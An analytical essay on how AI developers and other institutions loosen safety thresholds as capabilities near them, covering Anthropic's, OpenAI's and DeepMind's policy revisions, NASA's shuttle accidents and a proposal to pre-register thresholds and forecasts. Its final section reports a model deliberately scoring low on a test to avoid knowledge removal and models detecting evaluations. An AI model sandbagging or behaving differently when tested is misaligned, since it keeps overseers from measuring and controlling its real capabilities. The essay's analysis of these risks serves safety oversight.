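Upward drift is the repeated loosening of a threshold as capabilities approach it, without new evidence that the higher level is safe. Congress did something similar with the debt limit. Builders have the most to gain from a looser threshold and are the first to see a model approaching it. The experts surveyed in 2024 worried about such conflicts of interest, but their answers are not evidence of what builders do. AI companies have rewritten their safety policies several times, and NASA and the Energy Department have changed the safety limits on their projects.

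### How a rising cost moves the stopping point

Suppose a director must choose between pausing, which costs C, and continuing, which brings a probability p of a disaster that causes a loss of L. If a pause would prevent the disaster, the director should pause when the expected loss from continuing, p × L, is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a pause would do 1. The director should then pause once the chance of disaster passes 0.1 percent. A year later, the model is nearly finished and a pause seems to do 20 units of harm. The threshold is now 2 percent, although the disaster would be just as bad and nobody has learned anything new about the model. The director can accept 20 times as much risk while following the same rule and feeling just as careful.

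Suppose a score of 50 on the example test of 100 research tasks means a 0.1 percent risk, and the risk doubles with every five additional tasks completed. The risk reaches 2 percent after about 4.3 doublings, so the threshold would move from 50 tasks to about 72.

Part of the increase in C is real. Delaying a weak model by a month loses little, while delaying a model that can do useful research loses the work it would have done in that month. The computing cluster is also bigger by then, so more chips stand idle. But people tend to count losses they should leave out. The money already spent is gone whether or not the project pauses. A director may also treat a three-month pause as if it meant losing the model. And the losses from a pause are certain and immediate, with a general or a contractor ready to complain about each one, while experts dispute the probability of disaster.

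Rivals complicate the rule, because a pause may not prevent the disaster if one of them soon builds the same model. If a pause removes only a share r of the risk, the stopping point becomes C/(r × L). With C at 20 and r at one-tenth, the director would continue until the chance of disaster reached 20 percent. A builder that believes its rivals are reckless can justify almost any threshold this way. Because that belief may be correct, the argument is harder to dismiss than an appeal to money already spent.

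Builders may also count only part of the damage, L. A company's owners can lose no more than they have invested, even if the harm to everyone else is thousands of times greater. If builders count only a tenth of the damage, they will stop at ten times the risk the public would choose.

A threshold written early fixes the ratio while C is still small. If C really does rise, keeping the old threshold means giving up something of value, so loosening it may be defensible. But outsiders see only the new number, so they can't easily tell whether the builder had a good reason for the change.

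### Telling drift from learning

Four signs help to separate the two.

| Sign | Learning | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Some changes tighten and others loosen | Important changes nearly all loosen |
| Timing | Well before a model nears the threshold | Just before or after a model reaches it |
| Evidence | New evidence of safety came first | The reasons came later, or concern cost |
| Approval | People with no stake in the schedule agreed | Those who wanted to continue decided |

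Raising a threshold when a model is close to it is suspicious, but the timing isn't conclusive, because that is also when testers learn most about the threshold. If a model completes 52 tasks and the testers then discover that eight of the answers had leaked, they have a good reason to replace those tasks and test again. Counting how many changes tighten or loosen the rules can also mislead. A builder that tightened five reporting rules and abolished the pause would look stricter in a simple tally.

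Evidence is the most useful sign of whether raising a threshold is justified, but surviving earlier training runs does not prove that the next one is safe. If each large run carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, a project would still have about an 82 percent chance of completing ten runs without one.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. It defined capability thresholds and matched them to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its central commitment, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

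Anthropic's public log (2026) shows that some early revisions loosened its policy and others tightened it. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testers do worse elicitation. It also conceded that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that it could not reliably establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and it split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

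On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic called the change minor, and few outsiders could judge that, but the direction and timing both suggest drift toward weaker requirements. However, Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold, because it could no longer rule that out.

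By February 2026, the AI research threshold had the same problem. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that no longer included AI R&D-4.

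#### What version 3.0 gave up

Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the commitment to pause. At AI R&D-4, the old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy had a single research threshold, roughly the old AI R&D-5, and the company no longer promised to write such a case on reaching it. Anthropic also moved its strongest security goal, protection against theft by foreign governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

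Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and biology tests could not establish whether a model was safe or dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might find the higher safeguards impossible, since the research organization RAND considered the top level of its security scale "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

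Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, first disliked the change but later warmed to it. They still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have warned governments more credibly than a report admitting high risk. But they had always doubted that the company would pause. Its first policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second had widened that exception to cover a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep one the company would not honor, and they welcomed the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months.

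Version 3.0 shows at least three of the four signs of drift. The most important changes loosened the policy, and they came two weeks after Anthropic had trouble ruling out a threshold. Anthropic cited rivals, politics and poor measurement, and did not argue that more capable models had turned out to be safe. In terms of the rule, it argued that C was high and r was low. It may well have been right about both, and it made the argument openly. But the pause, which a reader in 2023 might have relied on, lasted only until it was likely to matter.

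Approval is harder to judge. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. This is a stronger check than a director acting alone would face, but nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

#### When the threshold arrived

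Some of the revisions since then have tightened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, the company redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to focus on models that could replace scarce human experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this was the main danger but worried that the company would overlook other routes to a weapon.

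The research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since July, is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, to two years of normal progress in one, plausibly due to automated research. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 each year, the threshold is an improvement by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. The company can also declare the threshold met if it only expects such a doubling.

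In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI R&D at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

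On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A company trying to avoid its own limit would have waited for a model that clearly crossed it, so this decision is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim that builders raise their thresholds as capabilities approach them.

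But much less now depends on the answer. Under the 2025 policy, reaching AI R&D-5 would have required either security against theft by states or a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and outside reviews of its risk reports. Williams and Freund had described how the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold, because doing so would trigger such demanding requirements. The November decision fits that account. Anthropic loosened the requirements and then admitted that it had reached the threshold while the evidence was still disputed, so the public got a more candid warning without the pause that was supposed to follow it.

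Anthropic then slowed down without being required to. It postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei has said the company may lengthen it.

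Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei denied any particular incident had caused the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a slower pace. He also wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He is asking Congress for something close to the commitment that his company gave up in February. This is consistent with the company's stated reason for giving up the commitment, since a law would bind its rivals too.

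Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2. The delay therefore depends on a decision by the company's leaders, who could reverse it without changing any rule. The delay may also have cost less than they feared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, but it suggests that builders can overestimate C.

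Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to modify a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's record fits both predictions fairly well. He would let builders loosen a threshold when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross that threshold, even if keeping it then looks foolish.

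### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI issued a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards were added, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower levels and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, handling it through usage rules instead. It also usefully made AI self-improvement a separate category. It could now release a model with high capabilities if it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that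 the danger had changed, say so publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The timing again looks bad, because OpenAI had warned two months earlier that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But it kept the biological threshold and applied it early. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It also suspended training in September 2026, although no model's score required it.

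Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has expanded to cover more dangers, but the company's promises have become more conditional. The May 2024 version covered autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Under it, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added a section on AI systems that deceive their operators, but warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on other developers adopting them too. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger related to the one OpenAI had just stopped tracking. It also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

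Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added or widened a provision that let them do less if their competitors did less. They read one another's policies, so these are not three independent cases, and each company can point to real competitors. Still, all three came to rely on the argument that r is low while their models were approaching thresholds for biological weapons.

These companies seldom raised a capability threshold outright, as in the example where it moves from 50 tasks to 72. More often, they changed what they had to do when they reached it. A state project could likewise keep its threshold at 50 tasks for a decade while the required response weakened from a halt to a safety review and then to a memo.

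### O-rings and foam

NASA's engineers came to accept damage that their own requirements ruled out, even though the agency had no shareholders. The joints of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. The design allowed no erosion of the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had burned into one. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and kept flying. From early 1984, more than half of the flights had erosion or leaks at these joints.

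In July 1985, after a primary ring in one nozzle joint failed to seal, the manager of the booster program imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for each flight that followed. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning because cold would stiffen the rings. They wanted a minimum of 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

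Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind the waivers. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested the ring would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so engineers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that a safety factor is the extra strength of a part that works as designed. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant something had already gone wrong for reasons nobody fully understood.

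The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the same decisions and called the process "the normalization of deviance". She argued that managers had followed the agency's procedures, examined data after each flight and sincerely concluded that the risk was acceptable, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to save time. Her account suggests that the third sign can mislead, because new evidence did come before many of the decisions to fly, but it mostly showed that earlier flights had survived. The other signs were clearer. The limit kept moving in one direction, and the people who moved it were also responsible for the schedule, which NASA hoped would reach 24 missions a year by 1990.

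NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam. Its requirements did not allow debris from the shuttle's external tank to hit the orbiter, but investigators later found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Over two decades, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers declined to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it, and let two more missions fly before the analysis was due. On the second, foam broke a hole in Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts.

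NASA was then trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had given managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. No foreign rival would have gained anything from a delay.

#### An authority over waivers

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority to take responsibility for the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would therefore have held at least three of the five powers over a threshold: setting it, ruling on results and granting waivers.

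The board drew partly on the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, especially the way it separated technical requirements from the managers who had to deliver ships on time.

NASA at first came fairly close to following the recommendation. From late 2004, its chief engineer appointed senior specialists to control the requirements in their own fields. In 2005 and 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved most of that authority to engineering chiefs at NASA's field centers. These chiefs report outside the programs they oversee, and a program normally needs their agreement to depart from a technical requirement. If the two sides disagree, they can take the dispute up separate chains of command, which meet at the administrator. NASA therefore made its engineers independent of the programs but never created a body that could resist a decision by its own leadership.

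The new arrangement faced a serious test in 2006. NASA had grounded the shuttle for two and a half years after Columbia, then for almost another year after a large piece of foam came off Discovery's tank in July 2005. Before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety formally recommended against flying until engineers had redesigned some of the remaining foam. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more dangerous schedule pressure before the fleet retired in 2010. The two officials accepted his decision because they thought the main danger was to the vehicle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

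Griffin weighed the downsides of a pause against the risk, much as the C/L rule describes, and he was responsible for both. The safe return does not prove him right. But this time the objections were in writing, the person who overruled them was known, and the public learned of the disagreement before the launch. In 1986, the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger had not heard about the engineers' objections. NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but it also redesigned the tank and inspected each shuttle in orbit, so the technical authorities do not deserve all the credit.

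### The Energy Department rewrites its own rules

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up a program for testing new reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of starting up at least three by July 4, 2026. Private companies would build them, and the department would authorize them without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department therefore had to judge the safety of projects it was under orders to complete by a fixed date.

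The department rewrote its internal safety and security orders for the program over the following months. NPR, which obtained the new versions in January 2026, reported that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and had shared the changes with the companies before the public saw them. The new orders loosened protections for groundwater and no longer required an engineer to take charge of each critical safety system. They also raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to open an accident investigation.

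That month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also told the department to stop using the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. Supporters of the change argue that the principle is expensive and that the evidence of harm from very low doses is weak. Scientists have disputed that evidence for decades. The department said its revisions removed unnecessary burdens without compromising safety, and some of the deleted pages were probably repetitive.

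Still, all four signs suggest drift. Nearly all the changes NPR described loosened the rules, and officials made them while working toward a deadline. One of the department's laboratories recommended dropping the principle on low doses, but only in July 2025, two months after the president ordered a reconsideration of radiation standards. The department approved the new orders itself without asking for public comment, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was losing its ability to issue formal advice on the department's weapons sites.

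No reactor had come close to a danger level when the department made these changes. The case therefore supports the claim that an agency with a deadline and control of its own rules may loosen them before it has built anything, which is a simpler claim than the one about rising costs near a threshold. Raising the trigger for investigations could also make the effects of that change harder to see, because investigators will look into fewer of the accidents that might show it was a mistake.

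### Whether a state project escapes the race

Supporters of a single national project argue that it would remove the main cause of drift in the companies' policies, because it would have no domestic competitors or investors. Aschenbrenner also expected a comfortable lead over China to leave time for safety. Anthropic's policy lends this some support. Under it, if the company had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its most capable model, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained and would delay its work as needed to get one. A national project that had absorbed the American companies would be in that position more often than any of them is now. A government also has reason to count more of L than a company does, because it is responsible for the whole population.

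The usual reply is that the race would continue between states. The U.S.-China Commission proposed its project as a way of "racing to" AGI, and even Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government can sue or regulate a reckless domestic company, but not a foreign one. It can negotiate, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than an agreement that both sides would stop at the same threshold.

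A race between states could move the stopping point even more, because each government would have to guess how far the other had got. Suppose the project's leaders believe they are a year ahead. A three-month pause might then do 2 units of harm and remove nearly all of the risk, so with L at 1,000 they should stop when the risk reaches 0.2 percent. If an intelligence report convinces them that they are only a month ahead, they might expect the same pause to do 50 units of harm and remove only half of the risk. They would then continue until the risk reached 10 percent, even though the model and its test scores had not changed.

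Such reports can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful, but the United States had already expanded its own missile program. An AGI project's lead would be harder to judge from satellite photographs, and some of the agencies making the estimates would also be waiting to use the model.

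A project may keep going even after its members learn that the race is over. Many Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the American government had other uses for the weapon by then. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news.

The reply about foreign rivals therefore relies too heavily on the original argument's assumption that competition makes builders loosen their limits. NASA had no competitor when it let the foam problem continue, and the Energy Department was mainly trying to meet a date the president had chosen. A single state project would not face pressure over quarterly earnings and could probably pause more easily, but it would still have to defend its budget and meet a schedule while the president waited for the result.

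## Registering thresholds and predictions before training begins

Outsiders find it hard to tell drift from learning because they usually see only the new threshold and the builders' reasons for it. Pre-registration would let them compare the new threshold with the original plan. Before training started, the project would deposit its thresholds, tests, predictions and planned responses with an outside holder. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials in a similar way since the early 2000s, which provides some evidence of how well the idea works.

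The AI industry accepts part of the argument. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, argues that setting thresholds before development gives everyone time to prepare for a danger, and that decisions about safety may otherwise become ad hoc. But a company that sets its own thresholds can also rewrite them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their policies.

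### What the project would deposit

For the test of 100 research tasks, the record would need six entries:

1. The threshold. Work stops at a measured score of 50, and the project must report a score of 30.
2. The hidden test set. The testers deposit the 100 tasks and the scoring rules, plus 100 reserve tasks in case some leak.
3. The elicitation method. The model gets ten attempts at each task and a listed set of tools, and the best attempt counts.
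4. The predicted score. The forecasters expect 35 and are 90 percent sure that the score will be between 25 and 48.
5. The planned response. At 50 or more, engineers stop training within a day, lock away the weights and stop using the model for research until the board accepts a safety case.
6. The decision-maker. One official, identified by name, must declare whether the model has crossed the threshold.

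The builders could not write all of this themselves, because they must not see the tasks. But they need some basis for a forecast, so the testers could run the project's smaller models on the hidden tasks in a sealed environment and give the builders only the scores.

Someone the project's leaders cannot dismiss should hold the record. An office that works for Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, would probably be suitable, since keeping a record and reporting on it does not require executive power. The technical board could keep a second copy. The project could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It would add random text to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a spy could find a secret threshold by hashing likely guesses. When the government declassified the file, historians could confirm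 that it was the original, which they cannot do for Compton's supposed limit of three in a million.

The holder would seal the record after the builders settled the training plan and before the main run began. That would be the board's first checkpoint in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. If the holder sealed it months earlier, the builders might change the plan so much that the forecast no longer applied. Once the run was under way, the builders would already have some idea of the result.

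After training, the testers would first run the test as registered and send the score to the holder. The holder would compare all six entries with what the project did and send a list of the differences to the board and Congress. The testers could then try newer elicitation methods. Any higher score they got would count toward the threshold, but the holder would judge the forecast by the score from the registered method.

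The project could still change an entry by filing an amendment with a date, a reason and the approver's name. The holder would keep the original with the amendment. An amendment filed the day after a bad score would raise more suspicion than one filed before the test.

### A forecast of 35 and a score of 52

Now suppose the model scores 52. The named official must declare a crossing, because the project registered a measured score of 50 as the limit, and nobody can use the margin of error to dispute this. The engineers must stop training and lock away the weights, and the builders must start on a safety case. The builders should have been prepared for this, since their own forecast was already above the reporting level.

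The director may still ask to raise the threshold to 60. But the holder would file that request next to the original threshold of 50 and after the score of 52, so outsiders could see that the change loosened the limit and followed the result. They could apply the four signs of drift without relying on anyone's memory.

The forecast also failed, because 52 is above the top of its range. A well-calibrated 90 percent range misses about one result in ten, and about one result in twenty lands above it, so a single miss is weak evidence against the forecasters. Two high misses in four runs would be much stronger evidence, because well-calibrated forecasters with independent errors would do that badly only about 1.4 percent of the time.

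The range also implies how much risk the board accepted. If its upper half roughly follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is 13 / 1.645, or about 8 points, and the chance of scoring 50 or more was about 3 percent. A board that approved the run partly because of that figure should recheck all the same people's other forecasts. If they used the same method to predict that the model would be poor at designing pathogens or escaping from the cluster, the board should widen those ranges before it relies on them.

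The testers would also have to find out why the forecast failed. A model with a true success rate of 48 percent would score 52 percent or more about one time in four, so the testers should run the reserve tasks while work stays paused. If the model does much worse on those, some of the original tasks probably leaked. If it scores about 52 percent again, the builders have made a more capable model than they expected and don't know why. Their safety case would have to explain why the model exceeded the forecast.

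The builders might also set the top of the range too low. If a run could go ahead without extra safeguards only when the whole range stayed below 50, they would have a reason to put the top at 48. A range of 5 to 95 would include the threshold, so they would need the safeguards before training. But a range that was slightly too narrow would be hard to spot in advance. The board could reduce the problem by getting separate forecasts from people outside the project and using the highest credible upper end.

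### What registration changed in medicine

In a clinical trial, researchers choose a main outcome, such as deaths from heart disease, to decide whether a treatment worked. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure happened to improve. The US government's public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, makes this easier to detect because researchers enter the main outcome before the trial starts.

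*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded the trials between 1970 and 2012. The paper covered only trials that cost more than $500,000 a year, because researchers usually publish the results of such large trials even when the treatment fails.

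Thirty of the trials were published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, and 17 of those (57 percent) found a benefit on the main outcome. The other 25 were published in 2000 or later, and all were registered in advance. Only two of them found a benefit on the main outcome, but 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main outcome, and the success rate could have looked much as it did before 2000.

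Kaplan and Irvin caution that their design cannot show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The later trials were also more likely to measure deaths, heart attacks and strokes instead of easier targets such as blood pressure. That difference alone does not explain the drop. Among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured such events, about 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

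The main implication for an AGI project is that it must name in advance the one test that will count. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent would score below a 50 percent threshold on about one test in seven. If the project ran five such tests on fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score, it would have about an even chance of reporting a score below the threshold.

#### Outcomes switched despite registration

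Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, because often nobody checked. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plan its researchers had made before it began. All five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines that require authors to report the planned outcomes and declare any changes. The team counted openly declared changes as correct.

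Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76 percent of planned main outcomes and 55 percent of secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, although each comparison took the team one to seven hours. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion, so their figures show how often authors broke the rules but not how much harm this did.

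Someone must be assigned to compare the record with the result before the decision is made. Even if the comparison takes seven weeks rather than seven hours, that is very little time for a program that spends billions of dollars. The person assigned also needs a legal right to send the comparison to Congress, because journal editors who had nothing to gain from corrections mostly refused to print them, and the leaders of an AGI project would have much more to lose. COMPare's team found one trial that listed different planned outcomes in each of two registries and its protocol. The AGI project should therefore have a single official record, and any copies should be identical to it.

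#### Trials and studies where registration changed little

Other research gives less support to registration. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favored the drug at least as often as unregistered ones. Companies may have registered the trials they expected to go well. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies reported positive results about as often as others, although their samples were larger. An AGI project could likewise register only the tests it expected to pass, so the board should decide which abilities need a forecast.

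Registering a plan seems to work better when a decision depends on it. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and about equally creative. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings. Researchers chose which format to use, so some of the difference may come from better researchers choosing registered reports. Still, these comparisons support registering the response to a score along with the threshold, because the builders then commit to the response before they know what it will require them to give up.

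### How well anyone can forecast an AI model's abilities

Developers can usually predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before training it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, explains that individual abilities are harder to predict because some appear abruptly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that two models with similar loss can have very different abilities. A project could therefore predict its next model's loss almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many research tasks the model would complete.

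Researchers can get some advance warning of an ability by training small models further on the task in question, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it normally would. They use the results to estimate whether a larger model will have the ability without that extra training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this can work for models that take up to four times as much computation. If the project's next run uses ten times as much computation as its last, the forecast has to extend well beyond that range.

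Predicting a model's score on one test from its score on another is imprecise. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models' scores on a software engineering test with their scores on a test of graduate-level science. Predictions of one score from the other had a 95 percent range of about 16 points either way, which corresponds to a 90 percent range about 27 points wide. The project's range of 25 to 48 is 23 points wide, so its forecasters would be claiming slightly more precision than that for a model that had not yet been trained.

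AI models have not solved the problem either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Anthropic's Claude models forecast how scores would develop during individual runs. Across eight sources of data, none beat simply repeating the latest score. When scores were flat, the models predicted gains that did not come. But repeating the latest score would be dangerous for an AGI project, because it never predicts that a model will cross a threshold.

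The most encouraging result concerns a very simple ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when language models would develop induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The forecasts were based on changes inside each model and passed a blind test that the researchers had registered in advance. They also produced no false alarms in 18 runs in which the researchers had deliberately blocked the ability, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. The researchers also published their failures, including four cases in which results met their registered conditions for abandoning an approach. This is good evidence that AI researchers can register forecasts and accept the results. But nobody has shown that the method works for predicting when a model could do a month of AI research, which is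 much more complicated than continuing a pattern.

Some dangerous abilities take too long to measure. For example, researchers may need months-long studies with human participants to learn how much a model would help people make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating the answer for a new model from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a formula fitted to studies of older models. The project could register that estimate and use it to restrict the model until the study was finished.

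#### Abilities added after the main run

A forecast of what the model can do after the main training run may soon be out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can raise performance substantially without more computation in the main run. Tools and extra time to reason can raise it further. The project should therefore state which version of the model each forecast covers, and register a new forecast before each later stage of training and each grant of new tools or permissions.

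Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November 2026 on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. If an AGI project registered only "the model's score", it could choose either result.

The same test shows how quickly a forecast can become useless. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. A forecaster who assumed steady progress from the first few months of results could easily have missed the change by tens of points. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that, on a coding test that regularly adds new questions, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the earlier results aged from one month to twelve. A registered forecast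 should therefore expire after a few months, and the project should have to file another before it continues. The hidden test also needs tasks well beyond what the threshold requires, or a model that has far exceeded the limit may look like one that has barely crossed it.

#### Scores that are too low

A model may detect a test and deliberately do badly. In 2024, the evaluation company Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test after letting it read that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored above 50 percent. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. A threshold at 50 of 100 research tasks could create the same incentive, and the model might learn about it from public documents. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could detect when evaluators were testing it.

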